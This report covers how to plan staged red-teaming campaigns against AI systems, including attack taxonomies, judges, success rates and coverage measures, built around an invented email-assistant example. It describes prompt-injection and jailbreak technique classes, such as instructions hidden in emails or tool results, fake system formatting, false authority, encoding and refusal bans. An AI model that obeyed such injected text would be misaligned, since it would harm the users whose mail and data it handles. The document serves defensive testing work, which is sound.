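# Staged red-teaming campaigns for AI systems: planning the first batch, adding later ones and keeping coverage

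## What a staged red-teaming campaign is

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before other people do. Attacks on AI systems are mostly text. A tester writes prompts meant to draw harmful output from a chatbot, or hides instructions in a document that an AI agent (a model that can act through tools) will later read. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, use the term broadly to cover both probing a language model for harmful outputs, manually or automatically, and updating the model afterwards to avoid them.

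A staged red-teaming campaign runs in rounds. The testers plan a set of attacks, run all of them, study the ones that succeeded, and use what they learn to plan the next set.

The *target* is the AI system under test, in one fixed version that includes both the model and the settings that govern its responses. These settings include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the temperature (how much randomness goes into each reply) and the limit on reply length (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). If a developer changes one of these between two batches, the testers have tested two different systems. An *attempt* is one adversarial input that the testers try on the target and score; it may be a single prompt, a full conversation or a complete agent run. A *batch* is a set of attempts that the testers plan together, before they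 know any of the results, and a *stage* is one batch plus the analysis that decides the next batch.

The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed by the judge's verdict. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automatic judges on identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one classifier counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another 7.7%, while a human annotator counted 5.0%. The first classifier mostly missed misinformation, and the second counted some refusals as successes, mostly refusals of requests about bombs and weapons. Systematic errors like these harm a staged campaign more than random noise would, because testers who relied on the second classifier would aim their next batch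 at a weakness that does not exist.

The denominator of a success rate needs the same care. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. The participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict after seeing the agent's response, and succeeded 8,648 times. They therefore succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions.

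Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate (ASR) estimates something definite only once the testers have stated a threat model: what counts as success, which attack goals they draw on and in what proportions, and what the attacker knows and may do. In a staged campaign, testers deliberately change those proportions from one batch to the next.

### The email assistant

In an invented example that recurs in this report, a company wants to test an assistant that reads its user's mail, searches the company's documents, and drafts and sends replies. The testers describe every attack by four *factors*, each with a handful of possible values, called *levels*.

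| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Harm type (6) | sends private mail to an outsider; sends a message the user did not approve; deletes or hides mail; gives a false summary; reveals its system prompt; writes abusive or fraudulent text |
| Technique (8) | plain request; false authority; urgency; role-play; imitation of system formatting; encoded text; a request split into harmless-looking steps; disguise as part of the user's task |
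| Language (4) | English; French; Hindi; Swahili |
| Channel (3) | user message; retrieved document; tool result |

A *cell* combines one level from each factor, for instance a French attack that claims false authority, is placed in a retrieved document and aims to produce a false summary. There are 6 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 576 cells. In the user-message channel, the user is the attacker. In the other two channels, the attacker is someone else who has placed text where the assistant will read it. For example, the body of an incoming email reaches the assistant as the result of a call to its mail tool. Dziemian and colleagues included such a scenario, in which a fake marketing email contained instructions to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary.

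The testers have 480 attempts, in two batches of 240. Even if they never try the same cell twice, 96 of the 576 cells will remain untested, and the first batch can cover at most 42% of them. One attempt per cell is also weak evidence, because each cell covers many possible wordings and the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next.

### Why campaigns run in stages

The plainest reason is the number of possible inputs. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) count about $10^{250}$ possible inputs of only 50 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text), given a vocabulary of 100,000. No budget is large enough to test a meaningful share of them. Sorting attacks into cells reduces the number to 576 but treats very different wordings as interchangeable, and 480 attempts are still too few to cover every cell.

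Most attempts also fail. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two prompt-injection competitions achieved their objective. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the rate ranged from 0.5% for the most robust of 13 models to 8.5% for the least robust. At these rates, a first batch of 240 attempts on the email assistant would produce roughly one to twenty successes. It may produce fewer, because the competitors saw the whole conversation before they wrote their injection, knew which action they had to trigger, and could adjust after every reply.

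Successful attacks have become rare only fairly recently, and their rarity is a poor guide to safety. In 2022 data from Ganguli and colleagues, attackers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, though some of the models had no safety training and independent reviewers often disagreed about what counted as success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which 3.4% of attempts succeeded (about 62,000 of 1.8 million), yet all 22 models failed repeatedly on every behaviour tested.

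If the few successes fell at random over the cells, there would be little point in a second stage. A success in one cell would carry no information about its neighbours, and the testers could as well fix all 480 attempts on the first day. Staging pays because successes cluster, and the evidence for that is decent without being conclusive. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that successful injections fall into separate regions, one for each way of constructing the text. They tested part of this. When they instructed a text encoder to attend to how an attack is built, its grouping of attacks agreed with their taxonomy about halfway between chance and a perfect match. That supports the idea of regions, but it leaves open where in them the successes lie. The competition results bear on this more directly: some strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families,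 while some pairs of model and scenario saw no success at all. (Participants chose freely where to attack, so a few of those blanks may only mean that nobody tried hard.)

When failures cluster, early results show where to look for more. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) based their method in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* on this. They sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl, a small language model, and found fewer than 1% toxic. They then trained a classifier on that sample and used it to train a second model to attack GPT-2-xl. With the attacker's prompts, 31% of the outputs were toxic.

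*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that scans twelve risk categories once and then favours those in which tests have failed. The system found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts on every target that had a baseline for comparison. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback. CART also has a strong model rewrite the prompts, which the replay condition does not, so part of the gain may come from better-written attacks rather than from learning from results.

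### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

Two other ways of testing resemble a staged campaign. One is a *fixed test set*, a list of attacks that testers write in advance and run unchanged on every target. It is the right tool for comparing two versions of a system, since both face the same inputs. But testers don't use the results to choose later attacks, and they miss any failure that needs slightly different wording to trigger it.

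An *adaptive attacker* chooses each attempt using the target's earlier responses, as a person does when they try another approach after a refusal. CART is adaptive because it selects each test after scoring the previous one, in effect running a campaign with batches of one. Real adversaries also adapt, and Dziemian and colleagues point to adaptive attacks that broke defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

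Testers learn more slowly from a staged campaign than from a loop that uses each verdict to pick the next test, because the plan changes only between batches. But they can run 240 attempts in parallel, they know beforehand which cells the batch will reach, and people can check the judge's verdicts before anything depends on them. Those checks matter because the measured failure rate can depend heavily on the judge. Zhang and colleagues ran their loop 49 times against a single target, Kimi K2.6, once for every pairing of seven models as attacker and judge. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, it was 27.7% under one judge and 77.0% under another. Because each verdict helped to pick the next test, differences between judges could compound.

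The boundary is blurry because a single attempt within a batch can be a long conversation in which the attacker reacts turn by turn. The campaign is still staged as long as the testers chose the set of attempts beforehand.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of letting early results decide later trials is older than AI. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which the experimenter decides after each observation whether to stop or take another. In 1951 George Box and K. B. Wilson described how an industrial chemist could test a small spread of conditions and then move the next experiments in the direction that had raised the yield. Software testers have too many combinations of settings to run them all, so they developed short lists of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. They also built fuzzers, programs that feed random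 inputs to software. Later versions keep any input that reaches new code and make variants of it.

Red teaming of language models was largely manual at first. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, hired 324 crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks with few instructions beyond a list of example topics. About 80% of the attacks came from some 50 people, and a few workers filled in the same template over and over. Despite its size, the dataset left out whole techniques. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python code, and the researchers' own informal testing turned up role-play attacks that the dataset lacked. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that free exploration might work better combined with a taxonomy of attacks drawn up beforehand.

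A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to generate half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the replies offensive. The researchers then used the questions that had worked, more than 18,000 of them, to train better attackers, which makes the study in effect a staged campaign. Their most aggressive attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but it had converged on a single trick, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

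### What a targeted batch costs

Attempts on a known weakness leave fewer for untested areas. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) attributes the narrow range of attacks that trained attackers produce to their reward, which favors success and gives no incentive to look elsewhere. Planners can develop the same bias without any training. When CART tested agents and found that malicious tool registration worked, it used more of its remaining budget on variants of that mechanism.

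Suppose the email assistant has two weaknesses. The first is that imitated system formatting works half the time when it arrives in a tool result, regardless of language or harm type, so 24 cells are weak. The second can also be exploited half the time, but it affects only four other cells. If the first batch tries 240 different cells at random, it should hit about ten of the 24 and produce about five successes, enough for an attentive tester to notice what they have in common. But there is a 39% chance that the batch produces no successes from the four-cell weakness.

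If the testers use all 240 attempts in the second batch on the formatting weakness, they can expect about 120 more successes, but about 320 cells will remain untried and the chance that they have missed the second weakness will still be 39%. If they use the whole batch on untried cells, they can expect about six more successes and will learn little more about the formatting weakness, but only 96 cells will remain untried and the chance of a miss will drop to 12%. The same assistant would have an ASR over the whole campaign of about 26% under the first plan and 2.4% under the second.

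The first campaign looks much better than the second if you consider only the ASR, as the field mostly does. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported ASR and 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated prompt injection, recommends that evaluators report coverage alongside ASR, which requires an agreed way of dividing up the space of attacks.

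## Dividing the attack space and measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of cells tested, so it depends on how the testers divide attacks into cells. The email assistant has 576 cells because its testers chose four factors with 6, 8, 4 and 3 levels. Adding a fifth factor with three levels, such as the tone of the message, would raise the total to 1,728. The campaign's 480 attempts could then cover at most 28% of the cells instead of 83%, even though the testing would be no worse.

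Each factor multiplies the number of cells, so testers should keep only the factors that they can set before an attempt and that could plausibly decide whether the attack works. They can still record other properties, such as conversation length, and look at them afterwards.

Every attack should fit exactly one level of each factor, but some attacks seem to fit two. An email that orders the assistant to forward a contract and claims to come from the IT department uses false authority. If the same order arrives inside a tag that looks like one of the assistant's own system messages, one tester may file it under false authority and another under imitated system formatting. The testers need a written rule, for instance that a claim made in prose is false authority and a claim made through tags or layout is imitated formatting.

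Definitions also have to work when factors are combined. For example, one harm type is sending a message that the user did not approve, but in the user-message channel the user is the attacker. This combination makes sense only if "did not approve" means that the assistant skipped a confirmation step it should have required. If a combination cannot occur, testers should remove it from the coverage denominator before they see any results.

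### PIATLAS, a taxonomy of prompt injections

The rule about prose and tags comes from PIATLAS, Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy of prompt injections. They began by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make a model comply, rather than by collecting and sorting attacks. In their simplified account, a model reads a text, attributes it to a source, ranks any instruction in it against those it already has, weighs the reasons given, judges the request within its situation, and chooses the form of its reply. Each of these six decisions depends on a different part of the text, and PIATLAS has one class for each part.

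| Class | Part of the text that the attacker changes | Techniques (sub-techniques) | One of the techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 7 (26) | adding a step to the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | the apparent source | 5 (14) | a counterfeit tool result |
| Obfuscation | how legible the text is | 8 (29) | encoding |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 7 (32) | a claim of authority |
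| Scenario framing | the situation | 4 (13) | a persona for the model |
| Output coercion | the form of the reply | 3 (18) | a ban on refusing |

The table adds up to 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The published listing has 131 sub-techniques, and *AutoPI*, a later study by the same two researchers, adds one for strings of meaningless characters, a technique that previously had none.

PIATLAS leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found the wording. For the email assistant, it would therefore subdivide only the technique factor, leaving harm type and channel as separate factors. PIATLAS treats a switch to another language as obfuscation, whereas the email assistant's testers made language its own factor. Either choice works, but a campaign that did both would count the same property twice.

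Annotators classify each attack from its text alone, without guessing the attacker's intent. They decode any hidden text first, because the other checks depend on the decoded words. They then look for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing and social engineering, in that order. They check for instruction manipulation last because every injection contains an instruction, and a bare command fits no other class. Short rules cover recurring cases. For example, assigning a persona to the model counts as scenario framing, while a sender claiming a role for himself counts as social engineering.

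*AutoPI* requires three properties of any taxonomy used to measure coverage. Its classes must not overlap, so that each success can be attributed to one class. It must follow a single axis, here how the text is built, so that a change of channel or goal is not counted as a new technique. Its units must be concrete enough for a language model to write an attack from each.

PIATLAS has the first property for pieces of text, but whole attacks usually combine several pieces. The median template from existing benchmarks uses three techniques from two classes. If an attack with both a fake tag and a claim of authority succeeds, the success counts for both techniques, although one may have contributed nothing. To find out which one mattered, a tester can rerun the attack with one of them removed.

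The labels are another source of error, because a language model usually assigns them. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 attack templates and quote the words behind each label. On 300 templates, the model's agreement with the first author was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both wrong and missing labels. Sub-techniques are harder to label. In *AutoPI*, a single labelling call got about 11% of its sub-technique labels wrong and missed 13% of those it should have assigned. One wrong label can mark a sub-technique as covered, so *AutoPI* uses three calls per text and counts a label only if at least two agree.

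Voting does not help when the labelling model refuses to answer. The provider's safety filter blocked 5% of the calls, so the count missed 10% of one attacker's successes but almost none of some others'. One person supplied the reference labels in each study, so neither study measured how well two people would agree.

Even with imperfect labels, the taxonomy shows gaps in coverage that a count of prompts would hide. One agent benchmark with 2,000 templates makes substantial use of only two of the six classes, while a set of 20 templates from an early study of indirect injection uses all six. These gaps matter because determined attackers use techniques that the benchmarks rarely include. Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in 5% of benchmark templates but in 69% of a sample from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant.

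### A grid for programs and instructions for people

PIATLAS divides attacks only by how they are constructed. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) crosses ten categories of risk with ten styles of attack and looks for an effective prompt in each of the 100 cells. The program first picks a cell. A language model then rewrites an existing prompt to fit that cell's risk and style, and a judge compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe reply.

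Picking the cell first prevents the rewriting model from skipping whole categories. But a prompt's label then records what the model was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote. In *AutoPI*, 78% of the successful injections that the attacker wrote for a particular technique showed that technique when labelled afterwards. Testers should therefore measure coverage on the finished text.

After 2,000 rounds against two Llama models, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies. Samvelyan and colleagues call this an attack success rate, but because the grid holds one prompt per cell, it is the share of cells they broke, and it leaves out most of their attempts. The figure also is not comparable with one from a different grid. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), for example, reused the method with twelve styles, which makes 120 cells instead of the original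 100.

Human testers cannot work through a grid as a program does, so they need a different form of guidance. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 testers written instructions in which a program had set up to five parameters at random. The instructions specified the rule that the model should break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), and a use case to imitate, such as searching for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a demographic group as the subject of the attack. The tester chose the topic. The testers and their colleagues produced and judged 8,360 conversations this way.

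The demographic parameter applies only to some rules, so some combinations of parameters are invalid, and coverage is measured as a share of the valid ones. The number of parameters is also limited in practice, because testers must keep them all in mind during conversations that averaged 16 turns.

### Tried coverage and success coverage

*Tried coverage* is the simplest measure:

$$\text{tried coverage}=\frac{\text{number of units with at least one attempt}}{\text{number of units}}$$

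A unit can be a cell, a single level, or a combination of levels from some of the factors. The email assistant's four factors give

$$6\cdot 8+6\cdot 4+6\cdot 3+8\cdot 4+8\cdot 3+4\cdot 3=158$$

pairs of levels, such as role-play in Hindi, and

$$6\cdot 8\cdot 4+6\cdot 8\cdot 3+6\cdot 4\cdot 3+8\cdot 4\cdot 3=504$$

triples, such as role-play in Hindi in a retrieved document. Every attempt covers one cell, six pairs and four triples.

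Measured coverage depends greatly on the unit counted. A first batch of 240 different cells chosen at random covers 42% of the cells, about 88% of the triples and very probably all of the pairs. The relevant figure depends on how many factors a weakness involves. The formatting weakness in the earlier example involves two, technique and channel, so a batch that covers all pairs is sure to include that combination at least once.

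Suppose the other weakness's four cells are the four language versions of one combination of harm, technique and channel. Because that combination is a triple, a batch can cover every pair without testing it.

A batch can cover a unit and still test it poorly. The random batch has a 39% chance of missing the four-cell weakness, but only 11 percentage points of that come from never trying the right triple. The other 28 points come from cases where the batch tries the triple and every attempt fails, and tried coverage still counts the triple in those cases.

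*Success coverage* counts the techniques or cells with at least one success, rather than at least one attempt. If the email assistant's testers spend their second batch on the formatting weakness, they can expect about 125 successes there over the campaign, but these cover only one of the eight techniques and at most 24 of the 576 cells. Repeating a trick therefore does not raise the figure. However, success coverage ignores frequency, so a technique that works once in a thousand attempts counts as much as one that always works.

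Low success coverage can mean that the target is robust or that the search was weak. If testers spread 240 attempts evenly over eight techniques, each technique gets 30, and one that works 5% of the time has a 21% chance of never succeeding. Tried coverage and the number of attempts per technique help readers judge which explanation applies. Testers can also run the same attacks on a target they know is weak. If the attacks fail there too, the search was too weak.

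A technique may show no successes because the target resists it or because the search missed a working attack, and *AutoPI* has an example of each. Its attacker succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, and with 9 against Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku is probably more robust, although its test had only a tenth as many scenarios and a stricter rule for counting labels. The three techniques that never worked for this attacker on Qwen, including emotional appeal, did work for a competing attacker, so the search had missed attacks that Qwen was vulnerable to.

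### Distances between attacks

Some measures of variety need no taxonomy. An encoder, a model that represents text as numbers, turns each attack into a vector of length 1, and attacks that the encoder treats as similar point in similar directions. For $k$ attacks with vectors $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the *mean embedding distance* is the average over all pairs:

$$\bar d=\binom{k}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-x_i\cdot x_j\right)$$

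The *Vendi score* estimates how many distinct attacks there are. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the $k\times k$ matrix whose entries are $x_i\cdot x_j/k$:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 if all the attacks are identical and $k$ if all their vectors are at right angles to one another. If 240 attempts consist of two unrelated texts, each used 120 times, the mean distance is 0.50 and the Vendi score is 2. With ten unrelated texts, each used 24 times, the mean distance is 0.90 and the Vendi score is 10. Adding more unrelated texts would then raise the mean distance only slightly, while the Vendi score would keep rising with the number of texts.

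Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, set out three conditions for a coverage measure: it should never fall when testers add tests, it should not depend on the order of the tests, and it should have a known maximum. Tried coverage and success coverage meet all three. Strictly, the mean distance and the Vendi score are not coverage measures, because they can both fall when a tester adds a copy of an earlier attack. Neither shows which parts of the attack space nobody has tried.

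A more serious objection is that rewording inflates distances. *AutoPI* cites earlier work in which trained attackers increased their measured diversity by changing capitalisation and adding irrelevant opening words. Damianakis and Psounis instructed an encoder to attend to construction, but wording still affected it. Pairs of templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques were grouped together only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

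Testers can limit the problem by replacing the attack's goal and any names with placeholders before they compute distances. They should also compare sets of equal size and repeat the calculation with a second encoder. Distances computed this way are a reasonable check on a taxonomy because they may reveal that attacks with many different labels are nearly the same text.

### Coverage inside the model

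Software testers often measure what share of a program's code their tests run. The corresponding measure for neural networks is *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold in at least one test. It also needs no taxonomy of attacks, but it has turned out to be of little use for judging safety tests. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) measured it on three open models of about seven billion parameters and found that an ordinary set of harmful prompts already activated 99% to 100% of the neurons. More elaborate neuron-level measures can still rise as prompts are added, but often for reasons unrelated to safety. When the researchers added harmless prompts to the set, the average of five such measures rose by 22% on one benchmark and by 43% on another.

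Kim and colleagues found a different fault in one of the five, Neural Coverage, which tracks how widely the outputs of neurons vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set might reveal more failures. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues saw differences of up to 10%. They don't oppose coverage measures for neural networks in general, and they mention one that correlates strongly with fault detection. It counts combinations of input features, much as testers count pairs of levels.

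Wei and colleagues keep the idea of looking inside the model but discard most of what is there. They record the model's internal activity on 100 harmful prompts and extract the 64 directions along which that activity varies most. For a new prompt $x$, the strength of direction $j$ is

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{T}\big(h(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activity on $x$, $\mu_0$ is its average over the 100 prompts, and $v_j$ is the direction. Three of their six criteria take the directions singly. They count the directions that at least one prompt activates, those that are among the strongest for at least one prompt, and the bands of intensity that the prompts reach. The other three look at combinations. One counts the pairs of directions that are active in the same prompt, out of 2,016 possible pairs. The remaining two sort prompts into clusters and count the clusters that the test set reaches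 and those in which some prompt lies far from the centre.

Harmless prompts inflate these criteria less than the neuron-level ones. Adding them raised the average by 0.8% on the benchmark where the neuron-level average rose by 22%. But these criteria can also saturate. On one of the three models, a plain set of harmful prompts already activated 99% of the directions and all of the pairs.

The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which most testers of commercial systems do not have. Because the directions have no names, a tester who learns that one is uncovered does not know what attack to write next.

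### What a list leaves out

A coverage measure based on a list cannot show what the list omits. For example, none of the email assistant's eight techniques constrains the form of the reply. Testers could try all 576 cells and report full coverage without ever forbidding the assistant to refuse or dictating how its answer begins, so they would miss a whole class of PIATLAS.

A list of attack classes can be checked for gaps by comparing it with other people's lists. Damianakis and Psounis compared their six classes with 44 earlier schemes, which contain 1,488 categories in total. They judged that 779 of these categories fit at least one of the six classes, 709 concern something else, such as delivery or goals, and none requires a seventh class. Because they made these judgments themselves, and all 44 schemes could miss the same kind of attack, they present the result as evidence rather than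 proof that their list is complete. They would add a class only for attacks that work through a new part of the text, cannot be treated as a technique of an existing class, appear in at least three independent sources, and need a different kind of defence.

Waiting for three sources makes sense for a shared vocabulary but not for a campaign. If even one attack fits none of the levels, the testers should file it under "other" and consider adding a level before the next batch.

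Records of real use can expose gaps that no published scheme would. Weidinger and colleagues mapped their testers' conversations alongside conversations that ordinary users had flagged because the model had misbehaved. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but about 1% of the testers'. Another 13% of the flagged conversations involved software or image analysis, which none of the testers' conversations did. The testers had followed instructions that focused on the rules of a safety policy.

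Adding a level halfway through a campaign lowers tried coverage. With a ninth technique, the email assistant would have 648 cells, and the 240 cells of the first batch would drop from 42% of the total to 37%. Testers should report both figures and the date of the change, so that readers don't mistake the longer list for a reduction in testing.

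## Planning the first batch

Once the testers have fixed their factors and levels, they must choose which cells to try first, usually without any results to guide them. For the email assistant, they have 240 attempts to distribute over 576 cells. They can draw cells at random, give every level an equal share of the attempts, build a covering array, or spread them evenly along numeric scales.

### Random draws and equal shares

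The simplest plan is to have a program draw cells at random, with the same chance for each. The batch's success rate is then an unbiased estimate of the average over all 576 cells. But the number of attempts at each level varies by chance. In a batch of 240 different cells, a technique gets 30 attempts on average, but the number can easily fall between 22 and 38.

People who pick their own attacks do not produce a random sample. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of attacks by human red-teamers, 696 conversations used impersonation or fictional scenarios and only 51 used automatic attacks. The automatic attacks succeeded more often (23.5% against 15.1%), but 51 conversations are too few to show which kind works better. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) studied a game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a secret. Players used different techniques on different models and difficulty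 levels, and some techniques never occurred at some levels, so the raw success rates do not show which technique is best. The researchers had to estimate statistically what would have happened if techniques had been assigned at random, but testers who plan a batch can assign them that way from the start.

If the attempts are divided equally within each factor, each technique gets 30 attempts, each harm type 40, each language 60 and each channel 80. The testers can then compare one technique with another, or one language with another, using the same number of attempts for each. However, all 30 role-play attempts could still be in English, and then the testers would not know whether a high success rate came from the role-play or the language.

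Testers can also balance pairs of levels. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack, allows at most five scenarios for each pair of service and attack type. This left 258 scenarios, but a time limit cut off the last 17% of them. Testers should therefore run a batch in random order, so that an interruption removes a few attempts of each kind instead of all the attempts of one kind. The benchmark also includes only scenarios that had at least partly worked against one model, Haiku. This is a sensible way to find strong attacks, but the success rate on these scenarios does not describe the attack space as a whole.

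### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a list of cells in which every combination of levels of any $t$ factors occurs at least once. The number $t$ is the array's *strength*, so an array of strength 2 covers every pair. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from ordinary software, a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. The system has 36 configurations, two of which are impossible. Nine of the remaining 34 are enough to cover every possible pair.

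For the email assistant, an array of strength 2 needs at least 48 cells, because six harm types and eight techniques form 48 pairs and each cell contains only one of them. A simple rule achieves this minimum. Number the levels of each factor from 0, in the order in which the example listed them. Then, for each harm type $i$ and technique $j$, set

$$\text{language}=(i+j)\bmod 4,\qquad \text{channel}=(i+2j)\bmod 3$$

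where "mod" means the remainder after division. The table shows the result, with En, Fr, Hi and Sw for the languages and u, d and t for user message, retrieved document and tool result.

| Harm type | 0 plain request | 1 false authority | 2 urgency | 3 role-play | 4 system formatting | 5 encoded text | 6 split request | 7 disguise as task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 sends private mail | En u | Fr t | Hi d | Sw u | En t | Fr d | Hi u | Sw t |
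| 1 sends unapproved message | Fr d | Hi u | Sw t | En d | Fr u | Hi t | Sw d | En u |
| 2 deletes or hides mail | Hi t | Sw d | En u | Fr t | Hi d | Sw u | En t | Fr d |
| 3 gives false summary | Sw u | En t | Fr d | Hi u | Sw t | En d | Fr u | Hi t |
| 4 reveals system prompt | En d | Fr u | Hi t | Sw d | En u | Fr t | Hi d | Sw u |
| 5 writes abusive text | Fr t | Hi d | Sw u | En t | Fr d | Hi u | Sw t | En d |

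Every row and every column contains all four languages and all three channels, and the first two rows contain all twelve pairs of language and channel. The 48 cells therefore cover all 158 pairs of levels, whereas a random draw of 48 different cells would cover only about four-fifths of them. With five attempts per cell, the array uses exactly 240 attempts, divided equally among the levels of each factor.

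But the array covers only 192 of the 504 triples, because it has 48 cells with four triples each. It could therefore miss the four-cell weakness from the earlier example, which is one combination of harm type, technique and channel in all four languages. The array includes a third of such combinations, each in a single language. If the weakness is equally likely to be any combination and half of the attempts at it succeed, the batch has a 68% chance of missing it, compared with 39% for 240 different cells drawn at random. However, the array gives testers five attempts in each cell, which helps them tell a weak cell from one lucky wording, and they can extend it to new triples in the next batch.

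The rule works only if every combination is possible. If some are not, testers can use a program that builds arrays that leave out the impossible ones. Qin and colleagues list several such programs, including ACTS and PICT.

### Whether failures need only a few factors

A covering array of strength 2 is a good plan if most failures depend on one or two factors, as they do in ordinary software. Qin and colleagues cite earlier analyses of fault reports, in which tests of all pairs of factors could detect over 70% of faults, tests of all triples about 90%, and tests of all combinations of six nearly all.

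The closest test of this assumption on AI systems is *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which studied models that answer questions about photographs. Wan and Wang altered the photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave every question 20 versions with only the image changed, 20 with only the text changed, and 400 with both changed. They ran every version of 1,500 questions on four small open models and collected about 2.6 million responses.

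On two of these models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, 29% and 26% of the questions that passed under each change alone failed under at least one combination of changes. These failures made up about 0.5% of the combined tests of those questions. Most were real, since about 90% recurred when the researchers reran them, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures.

Average accuracy hides the interaction between image and text changes, because the loss from making both is almost exactly the sum of the losses from each change alone. Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.5% of the unaltered questions correctly, 69.4% after a single change and 67.3% after changes to both image and text. The same is true of the other three models.

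Wan and Wang also tried covering arrays. They split each combined change into four factors (the kind and strength of the image change and of the text change), so that 25 tests covered every pair of levels. These tests found 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions on the two Qwen models, compared with about 43% for random tests and 65% and 68% when starting with the strongest changes.

The array beat random testing on all four models, but it still missed almost half of the vulnerable questions on the Qwen models, because a failure can depend on all four factors. If the researchers had treated the 20 image changes as levels of one factor and the 20 text changes as levels of another, every failure would have involved just two factors, but covering all pairs would have taken all 400 tests. The number of factors involved in a failure, like coverage, depends on how testers divide the space.

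Testers of the email assistant can't start with the strongest changes, because neither languages nor techniques have a natural order of strength. Another of Wan and Wang's results is easier to apply. When they ordered the tests by how often other models had failed them, 25 tests found about 80% of the vulnerable questions. Testers who have results from an earlier version of the assistant should therefore use some of the first batch on attacks that worked on that version.

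Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, reach a more favourable conclusion about low-order tests. They took four image tasks and one language task, chose three kinds of alteration for each, and measured accuracy at every combination of six severity levels, including zero, which gives $6^3=216$ tests per task. They trained a statistical model on the 91 tests with at most two alterations and used it to predict the 125 tests with three. Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, though this figure includes the tests used for training. For tests with all three alterations at their more severe levels, none of which were in the training data, the predicted average accuracy was off by at most 11 points. The method also worked with four alterations, and low-order tests made better training data than the same number of randomly chosen tests.

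The two studies are consistent, because Arif and colleagues predicted accuracy averaged over a whole dataset, and Wan and Wang's data also show almost no interaction at that level. Wan and Wang's result is more relevant to red-teamers, who look for individual failures. However, neither study used attacks. They tested accidental problems, blurred images and typing errors, and an attacker would deliberately look for combinations that work.

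An attack technique and a language can produce far more unsafe responses together than either does alone. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested two jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's refusals) in ten languages. With one of them, GPT-4o gave unsafe responses 15% of the time in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. Without a jailbreak, the Bengali rate was 8%, so testing the jailbreak in English and plain requests in Bengali would have given little warning. The other jailbreak succeeded between 44% and 65% of the time in every language.

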